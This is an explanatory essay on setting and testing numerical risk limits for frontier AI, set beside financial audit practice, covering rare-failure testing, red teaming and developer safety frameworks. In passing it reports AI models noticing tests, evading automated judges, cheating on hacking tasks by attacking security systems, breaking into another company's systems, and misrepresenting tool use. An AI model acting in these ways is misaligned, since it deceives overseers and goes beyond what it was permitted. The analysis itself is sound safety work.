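There might be five pathways: biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks, irreversible actions by agents, and loss of human control. If the auditor holds back half the ceiling and divides the rest equally, each pathway's limit is 0.0001 × 0.5 / 5 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000 a year.

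For biological weapons, the auditor can convert this into a limit on the chatbot's answers. Let *R* be the number of dangerous requests a year, and *q* the chance that an answered request ends in catastrophe. The largest share of dangerous requests that the chatbot may answer is

*s* = *l* / (*R* × *q*)

With a million dangerous requests a year and a *q* of one in a million, *s* is 0.00001, so the chatbot is allowed to answer at most 1 dangerous request in 100,000, or 10 a year. The earlier calculation allowed about 100 a year because it used the whole ceiling for one pathway and kept no margin.

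The result depends heavily on *q*.

| Chance that an answered request ends in catastrophe | Share of dangerous requests the chatbot may answer | Answers allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 a year |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 10 a year |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 every 10 years |

The rows differ only in an estimate that nobody can check, yet the strictest limit is 10,000 times lower than the loosest. The number of requests also matters, and it has to include repeated attempts. If the chatbot answers 1 dangerous request in 1,000 at random, someone who tries 1,000 times has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one answer.

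The split need not be equal. Campos and colleagues compare the limit to a budget, and would let a developer allot more of it to abilities with large benefits, such as coding. In this example, the auditor could allow 3 in 100,000 for cyberattacks and 1 in 200,000 for each of the other four pathways, and the total would still be half the ceiling. Regulators can also combine separate limits into one, as they did for US rocket launches. Koessler and colleagues describe how the rules once set a limit of 30 expected casualties per million launches for each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic release and blast pressure. In 2016 regulators replaced these with a single limit of 100 for all three together, which is close to the old total of 90.

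The manufacturer's auditor could let the limits for inventory and customer bills add up to more than performance materiality, because errors in accounts can partly offset each other. Chances of catastrophe never offset each other, so the limits for the pathways should not add up to more than the amount available. A low risk of cyberattack, for example, does not reduce the risk from biological weapons.

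Caputo and colleagues point out that society accepts the risk from all AI companies together, so one developer's ceiling is only part of the total. If ten developers each ran a separate risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 1 in 1,000 a year, and about 5 percent over 50 years. To limit the whole industry's risk to 1 in 10,000 a year, a government would have to limit each of the ten developers to about 1 in 100,000, before any division among pathways.

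### How large the margin has to be

The half held back works like the $1.5 million gap between the manufacturer's overall materiality and performance materiality. It leaves room for unlisted pathways and for estimates that turn out too low. Ziosi and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for such a margin to cover improvements in a model after its assessment, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that users get around. They also found that developers often leave the margin out.

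OpenAI describes a kind of margin but doesn't give a number for it. When it could not rule out that a model had reached a capability threshold, it treated the model as if it had.

A margin of half protects only against a total risk up to twice the estimate. That may be enough for accounts, where an auditor knows roughly how large the company's errors were in earlier years. For *q*, a hundredfold error is quite possible. Suppose the auditor assumes 1 in 1,000,000 and allows 10 answers a year, but the true figure is 1 in 10,000. The risk from biological weapons alone is then 10 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 1,000 a year, which is ten times the entire ceiling, including the margin.

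Caputo and colleagues would make the margin larger when measurement is less certain, and larger still for more dangerous systems. If every pathway's estimate could be a hundred times too low, the auditor would need to hold back 99 percent of the ceiling. Each of the five pathways would then get 1 in 5 million a year, and the chatbot could answer only 1 dangerous request in 5 million. No financial auditor works with a performance materiality of 1 percent of the overall figure, because the testing would cost far too much.

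### Whether the estimates are too uncertain to use

With inputs this poor, it is fair to ask whether the calculation should influence any decision. Aircraft engineers can defend a figure of one in a billion without waiting a billion hours. If an aircraft has three independent hydraulic systems and needs only one, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in that hour is one in a billion. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that this doesn't carry over to AI because nobody can break a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates, and the model may fail in ways its designers never listed. OpenAI acknowledged a similar difficulty in September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company calls safety cases something to aim for, and says the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to match because each level of capability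 brings new complexity.

The information needed to estimate *q* is also split between companies and governments. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence about attackers. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a numerical score can hide this uncertainty and look more precise than it is.

A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Suppose a developer finds that its chatbot answers 1 dangerous request in 10,000, which is ten times too many. It can improve the safeguard or revise *q* from one in a million to one in 10 million. Revising *q* is much cheaper, and outsiders would struggle to prove the new figure wrong. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors and asking different people to estimate each step of an attack, such as acquiring materials or releasing the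 weapon, so that no one person controls the result.

Defenders of numerical limits reply that a developer who states no number still relies on one. Campos and colleagues argue that developers set their tolerance implicitly when they choose safeguards, and that most outsiders can't tell what it is. Running the formula backwards can reveal the assumptions behind a safeguard. Suppose a chatbot received a million dangerous requests a year and answered 50,000 of them, or 1 in 20, the most that xAI's limit would allow on its test. To keep the biological pathway within 1 in 100,000 a year, each answer's chance of ending in catastrophe would have to average less than 1 in 5 billion. Questions in a test may be much less dangerous than real requests for weapons advice, so xAI need not believe the risk per answer is that low. But once the figure is stated, a biologist can dispute it. Stelling and colleagues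 add that a stated tolerance lets outsiders see when a company later weakens it.

Wisakanto and colleagues would handle the uncertainty by estimating in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and recording the assumptions behind each one. An assessor might put *q* between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000. The chatbot's limit would then lie between 1 dangerous request in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and everyone could see that the range was wide because of *q*.

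Leaving out the numbers does not remove the uncertainty, but the numbers are not good enough for an auditor to certify that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 a year. Koessler and colleagues accept this, and recommend that risk estimates inform decisions without determining them until the estimates become more reliable. An auditor can still count dangerous requests, measure how many the chatbot answers, and insist on a value of *q* from the pessimistic end of the range. If that value is 1 in 10,000, the chatbot can be allowed to answer at most 1 dangerous request in 10 million, and confirming that rate would take tens of millions of test requests.

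## What testing can show about very rare failures

### How many clean tests an auditor needs

An auditor can work out the number of test requests from the chance that none of them produces a failure. If a chatbot answers a share *p* of dangerous requests, it refuses each one with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that it refuses all of *n* independent requests is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

For 95 percent confidence that the rate is below a limit, the auditor needs so many requests that a chatbot exactly at the limit would have only a 5 percent chance of refusing them all. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

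*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Tests needed, with no failures |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | About 30 million |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion |

A financial auditor who tolerates a 5 percent failure rate in payment approvals needs to check 59 payments and find that all of them were approved. The limits of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million were calculated earlier for the chatbot, under different guesses about how often an answer leads to an attack. The aviation limit is one failure in a billion flight hours, and a fleet flying 50 million hours a year would need 60 years without a failure to confirm it. If the agent at the chemical plant is allowed to open the valve wrongly at most once in 5,000 years, the auditor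 would need 15,000 plant-years without a wrongful opening.

The 95 percent describes how reliably the test catches a bad system, not the probability that a system that passes is safe. A good system can also fail the test. A chatbot with half the permitted failure rate has a 78 percent chance of answering at least one of the requests, and its rate must be about one-sixtieth of the limit for it to have a 95 percent chance of passing. An auditor can decide in advance to allow one failure, but the test then needs about 4.7 / *p* requests, or 470,000 for a limit of 1 in 100,000.

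### When the formula stops working

The calculation is valid only if the tests are sampled independently from real use, the system stays the same, and the auditor can recognise a failure. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) similarly distinguishes a benchmark score, which summarises behaviour on selected tasks, from reliability, the probability of working without failure in future use under stated conditions.

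A financial auditor can sample payments at random from a company's ledger, which lists all of them, but nobody has a list of the requests that a chatbot will receive next year. Small differences between requests can also greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to reword each of 309 harmful questions in 25 ways that weren't meant to trick the model being tested. When Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, was asked a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, one rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from less than 1 in a million to 19 percent.

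Suppose one dangerous request in 10 million has a wording that always gets weapons advice. A random test of 300,000 requests would miss it 97 percent of the time. But attackers look for such wordings, and once one of them finds it and posts it online, the failure rate for everyone who copies it is 100 percent.

Updates cause a different problem, because a clean record is evidence only about the version that produced it. A repair can introduce a new fault worse than the old one. Chatbots also change between releases. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's models and found that the typical rate varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this.

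Some models can also tell tests from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it which were tests. It labelled at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real conversations. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test could pass 30 million tests and still fail in use, though recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in one.

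The auditor also has to judge the answers. Reading 30 million answers at a minute each would take 500,000 hours, so the auditor would need an automated judge. A judge that misses half of all failures at random doubles the number of tests needed. A judge with a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would send about 3,000 harmless answers to human experts, which is manageable. But if the judge always misses one kind of dangerous answer, more testing will not reveal it. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful answers that the judge would miss.

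### Why testing could not certify flight software

Engineers faced the same problem decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years on average for the first failure, and testers running 10,000 copies would still wait about 114 years.

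Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then examined two ways to reduce testing. One was to fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first repair and 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years, because testers find the frequent faults early and the remaining ones rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, also from 1993, cited data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running.

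The other way was to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together in about 3 of every trillion runs. But when the researchers Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard, and different programmers make mistakes on the same ones. Proving that shared failures are rare enough takes as much testing as proving the whole system reliable enough.

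AI developers also use several safeguards together, such as a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests and a separate filter that checks its answers. As with the layers in the audit risk model, multiplying their failure rates understates the risk if one cause can defeat both. An attacker who disguises a request in code may well get past both.

Littlewood and Strigini asked what a clean record implies about the future. For someone who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability, the chance that it runs for a further time *t* without failing, after a clean test of length *t*₀, is

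*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. To have an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, it must already have completed a billion. By the same rule, if the chatbot has passed 300,000 tests without failure, it has a 23 percent chance of refusing all of the next million dangerous requests, the number it receives in a year in the earlier example. People who begin with strong confidence in a program can reach higher figures, but most of their conclusion then comes from that initial confidence, which they need other evidence to justify.

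Chatbots are easier to test than flight software in one respect. Butler and Finelli noted an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in testing. Suppose a system that receives 10 inputs a second in use needs a million years of testing. If it received only one input a month in use, testers running 10 a second would need only 16 days. If a chatbot gets a million dangerous requests a year, 30 million tests represent 30 years of use, and a developer can run many copies at once. The plant agent benefits less because its decisions depend on equipment that testers would have to simulate.

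In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made very large simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then about the simulation and the judge. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected a common reading of their earlier paper, that testing can never support a claim that failures are rarer than about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

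### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A test in which a chatbot refuses every dangerous question doesn't show which refusals were much closer to failure than others. The chatbot might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering one question and a 1 in a trillion chance of answering another, and would probably refuse both if asked each once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these differences to predict failures in much larger sets of questions than they had tested.

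They calculated the chance that each question would produce a harmful answer and looked at the riskiest questions. In a larger set, the riskiest question tends to be worse. If *p* is the chance of a harmful answer from the riskiest of *n* questions, they found that it roughly follows

−ln *p* = *C* / *n*ᵏ

where *C* and *k* are constants that they estimated from the ten riskiest questions in the test. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a 1 in a million chance of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The formula then gives the remaining rows of this invented example.

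| Number of questions | Chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest one |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 |

An auditor who asked the first 1,000 questions once each would probably see no failure, yet could predict trouble at 100,000.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value, compared with 72 percent over a wider range of test sizes. The average error was a factor of about 50. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error. Most of these experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, because that can be calculated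 directly from the model's probabilities. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

The forecasts extended to at most 1,000 times the size of the test, and they assumed that the test questions and later questions came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model, so the method doesn't solve the problem of the wording that spreads online.

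Later researchers tried to measure the small probabilities directly. Angell and colleagues first showed how much a single try can miss by putting 313 harmful questions to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 percent of the questions. After 10,000 tries per question, 74 percent of the questions had produced at least one harmful answer.

To avoid so many tries, they altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, and then corrected for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a failure. The estimated rate is the average

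(1/*k*) × Σ *h*ᵢ × (*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

over *k* answers, where *h*ᵢ is 1 if answer *i* is harmful and 0 if not, and *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the chances that the original and altered models give that answer. Statisticians call this importance sampling. With it, Angell and colleagues could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary tries. Some of their estimates were far lower, down to 5 in a trillion, and 10,000 tries cannot check a figure like that. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and they applied it only to small models answering single questions.

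*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes how importance sampling can give badly wrong estimates if the altered model fails in different ways from the original. If the original sometimes reveals a recipe as a poem and the altered model almost never does, the sample will usually contain no poems and the estimate will be too low. If a poem does turn up, its enormous weight can dominate the estimate. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and keep shifting effort towards half-written answers that seem to be heading for a failure.

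A related approach estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into more common steps. If 1 in 10 answers reaches one level of severity, 1 in 10 of those reaches the next, and so on, an answer has a 1 in a million chance of reaching the sixth level. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this approach to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers. They needed no access to the models' internals and sometimes as few as 200 tests. But they generated the prompts artificially and warn against treating the results as rates in real use.

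*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares several methods on tiny models with known true rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Importance sampling over inputs often found no failures for the rarest events and so estimated their rate as zero. Another method tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that auditors of catastrophic risk may prefer a method that errs on the high side, even if it is less accurate overall.

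In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues could check their forecasts against real use, but only for more common failures. They took past ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. After release, they measured the same kinds of misbehaviour in live conversations. Across about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, of how often it would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the live system. For GPT-5.4 as a whole, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming the same rates as for the previous model, although they did better where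 rates changed substantially.

According to OpenAI, the lowest failure rate the simulation method can measure is about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 90 percent chance of not appearing in a simulation of a million. Outside auditors can run a weaker version of the method on public chat records. Its estimates are off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when the method uses OpenAI's own data.

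### Searching for a failure

In adversarial testing, or red teaming, testers deliberately try to make the system fail instead of sampling requests at random, and they adjust their approach whenever something seems to work. One success proves that the failure is possible. Testers may find in an afternoon a flaw that random requests would not reveal in years.

A red team's success doesn't show how often the system will fail in use. Suppose a team makes 5,000 attempts and three of them get the weapons advice. The fraction 3/5,000 reflects the team's skill and persistence. To calculate a failure rate, an auditor would also need to know how often real users send requests like those three, which might be once in 1,000 requests or once in a trillion. Importance sampling also steers tests towards failures, but statisticians who use it record how much more likely they have made each one and can correct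 for that, whereas red teams have no such record.

A search that finds nothing doesn't set an upper limit on the failure rate either. The formula 3 / *p* doesn't apply because the attempts were neither random nor independent. The team may have spent all 5,000 attempts on one kind of trick when another would have worked at once. Jones and colleagues also note the opposite error, in which a search finds a failure so rare that it would never happen in practice.

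That second error matters less when the danger is deliberate misuse, because attackers also search for prompts that work. An auditor can also repeat a successful prompt to measure how often it works. Suppose the chatbot's limit is 1 in 10 million, which allows one answer per decade if it receives a million dangerous requests a year. Now suppose a red team finds a prompt that works 30 times out of 100. If four people each used that prompt once, the expected number of answers would be 1.2, more than the limit allows in a decade. The auditor can fail the chatbot on that evidence, but could not have passed it just because the red team found nothing.

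## What developers' safety frameworks require instead of an error limit

An auditor can't get a failure rate from a red team that finds nothing, but the developer still has to decide whether to release the model. Developers decide this under their safety frameworks, most of which set no tolerable failure rate. Instead, the developer names a capability that would make a model dangerous and commits to having safeguards ready when a model acquires it. People inside the company then judge whether the safeguards are good enough. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation group METR, lists 12 developers with published frameworks and puts capability thresholds first among the common elements.

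### From a threat to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts with the ways a model could cause severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, meaning that nobody could have caused the same harm with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. The three dangers that qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

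OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for each danger. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it meaningfully helps a novice trying to create a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the laboratory work on a biological threat without human intervention.

Next, OpenAI tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, to learn what the model can do. Automated tests have preset scores that suggest a threshold may be near, and slower studies, such as laboratory trials with human participants, can check the result. A high score means that safeguards have to be in place before release, or during development if the model is Critical, but it isn't a failure in the auditor's sense.

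OpenAI then lists the ways the harm could occur in the planned release and assigns safeguards to each. For every safeguard, it chooses a measure of effectiveness and an "efficacy threshold". The threshold is the framework's closest equivalent to a financial auditor's tolerable rate of deviation, but OpenAI sets it case by case.

In the last step, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company reviews the evidence and recommends whether to release the model. The company's top leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

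### Four ways to word "safe enough"

Anthropic and Google DeepMind follow much the same sequence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. The three companies describe the standard for a dangerous model differently.

| Developer | Standard | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | A "strong argument" that people will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy |
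| OpenAI | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | Remaining risk at "an acceptable level" | Google's internal governance bodies |

Anthropic's phrase leaves open how large a rise is significant. Suppose the chance that a small group causes a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 a year without a model and 1.3 in 1,000 with it. One reader might object to this as a 30 percent rise, while another might dismiss it as an extra 3 in 10,000. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the rise amounts to 300 expected deaths a year.

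As models become more dangerous, Anthropic makes the standard stricter by naming stronger attackers rather than setting a lower failure rate. The argument has to cover individuals and fairly small teams for known chemical and biological weapons, well-funded groups for new weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse, and teams backed by the most capable states for models that can automate AI research.

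OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges what counts as "sufficiently", based on the model's abilities, the threat, the evidence about safeguards and the risk already present from other companies' models. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance.

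Google DeepMind is the most open about using judgement. It says its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" and that safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". It can also accept weaker protection for a model's weights if it judges that the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes parts of the April update but criticises the company's reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability.

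Financial auditors also use phrases without numbers, such as an "acceptably low" audit risk. But the manufacturer's auditor also has a figure for materiality, so a second auditor could check the conclusion by comparing the $2.9 million of uncorrected error with the $5 million limit. An auditor of OpenAI could confirm that the advisory group met and read the right reports, but would have no figure to compare with the result.

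xAI provides the contrast. An outsider can check its 2025 limit, fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions answered, with as few as 59 questions. It is also a loose limit, because a chatbot could comply and still give an answer to someone who kept asking.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold safety buffer between a tested model and the next threshold. Anthropic dropped this figure in October 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. It is reasonable to distrust a particular number for that reason, but whoever decides still has to leave some margin, and outsiders can no longer see how large it is.

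### Why Anthropic stopped promising an acceptable level of risk

The "strong argument" in the table is mostly a recommendation to the whole industry, not a promise that Anthropic will meet it regardless of what other developers do. Version 3.0 introduced this distinction in February 2026, replacing a promise that sounded much firmer.

Anthropic had earlier described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". This commitment covered absolute risk, meaning the total risk from Anthropic's models after safeguards, regardless of what other companies did. It implied that the company would pause if it could not make a model safe enough. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe escape clauses in the older versions. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions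 only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic's current policy lists the company's own plans in one column and what it thinks every leading developer should do in another. For known biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing protections, which include filters that block dangerous answers, restrictions on access, and rewards for people who find ways around the filters. It expects these protections to meet the industry-wide standard but says it cannot guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

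Anthropic also publishes goals and reports on whether it has met them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal, set in February 2026, to build an internal method for getting past its own weapons filters that would match or beat all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic declared the goal complete in October, ahead of its January 2027 target. The goal compares Anthropic's red team with other testers, and a better red team finds more flaws but doesn't establish how many remain.

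The company's reason for the change is a collective action problem. The world's risk depends on all developers, so if one careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies likewise wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development.

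Anthropic still makes stronger promises for two situations. If it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay until it can make the strong argument. If all the rivals with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Both promises depend on evidence about rivals that Anthropic admits it often won't have.

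Williams and Freund, AI policy researchers at GovAI, worry that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would cost the company a great deal, so governments would see it as a sign that the danger was serious. A report that called the risk too high while the company carried on would not have the same effect. They also expect some developers to use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. They argue that a company that blames a lack of regulation should campaign harder for it.

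They nevertheless came to view the change more favourably, because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause and prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would break. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring that a model had reached a threshold, which would trigger expensive safeguards or a halt. Financial auditors would recognise a similar incentive in a bonus that depends on reported profit.

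The collective-action argument is strongest when rivals would build an equally dangerous model at about the same time. Any developer can claim this about its rivals, and Anthropic said in its July policy that the situation had not yet arisen. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. So the weaker text did not prevent a pause, and Anthropic had written that it would strongly consider one even where its commitments didn't require it. But an auditor can't hold a company to a pause that is voluntary.

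### When rivals' models count

Anthropic's safety framework lets it justify a release partly on marginal risk, by arguing that its models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models unavoidably pose. If the industry's absolute risk is high, Anthropic must describe how its abilities and safeguards compare with its rivals', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and set out the benefits of continuing. It must also report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an independent body that helps choose the board) must approve the report, in addition to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

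OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. The reduction must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's considerations include other public models. It reasons that if similar models have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk.

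Several small additions can still make a large one. Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, and ten developers release models one after another. Each compares the risk with what it was just before its own release, finds a rise of 10 percent, and decides that this is not significant. The final risk is

0.001 × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 0.0026

or 2.6 in 1,000 a year. The total has more than doubled although every developer applied the same reasonable-looking test. The manufacturer's auditor avoided this mistake by keeping a running total of errors that were each too small to matter, but no auditor keeps such a list for all AI developers together.

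A fixed baseline prevents this drift. For its High threshold in biology, OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools of 2021. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The companies use these baselines to decide whether a model counts as dangerous, but when they decide how much protection a dangerous model needs, they can still compare it with whatever their rivals have released since.

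### Astra and the missing Critical standard

OpenAI first had to apply Critical, the top level of its framework, in 2026. If a model reaches that level in biology, cybersecurity or AI research, OpenAI must halt its further development until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025, OpenAI had no Critical model and expected to update the framework before it had one.

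OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in some training of its latest models. The pause was a response to both Astra and an incident in which another OpenAI model had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI said that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and that it would "evolve" the document. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a rewrite of a framework that no longer fits the systems OpenAI is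 building.

OpenAI formally made the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). It concluded that Astra, with the right tools, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra had scored 100 percent on a test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, during which Astra found and exploited two previously unknown ones. In assessments led by human experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

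In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About 1 attempt in 12 got past the model's own refusals. OpenAI backed up those refusals with filters, monitoring and restrictions on risky accounts, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company planned to restrict the most advanced abilities. OpenAI's announcement did not include a failure rate for all the layers together, or the failure rate that would have led OpenAI to withhold the model.

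It is hard to tell whether OpenAI obeyed its own rule. It held back its largest training run until 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place, but continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. The framework contained no Critical standard against which to check those requirements. A defender could argue that OpenAI had not yet found Astra to be Critical, and that the new requirements were the standards the framework called for. But OpenAI wrote the requirements and judged Astra against them within a few weeks, rather as if the manufacturer's auditor had chosen the $5 million limit after starting to add up the errors. The process did delay work on the company's most important model, which counts against the idea that it was only for show.

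OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework by early December 2026. In late September it was still working out how to codify its new training practices. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed industry-wide standards that would require developers to show adequate safeguards at each successive threshold before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the exact threshold or how to pass the first check.

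### Whether capability is a good guide to risk

Critics of capability thresholds argue that a model's capabilities are a poor proxy for the harm it is likely to cause. In its tests of Astra, for example, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left them a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, tried this in 56 percent of tests when run without its usual safeguards. Astra, rated Critical, never tried. On that evidence, the more capable model was less likely to attack without permission, but it could still do more damage if it ever did, or if criminals got control of it. Finding no attempts also can't establish that the rate is very low unless OpenAI ran a great many tests.

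A threshold can also miss risks that fall below it. Google DeepMind considers a model that reaches none of its capability levels an acceptable risk, because such a model should not be able to contribute substantially to the scenarios the company has identified. That assumes the company has identified the right scenarios and set the levels correctly. In April 2026, the company added a lower set of levels for significant risks that appear before the critical ones.

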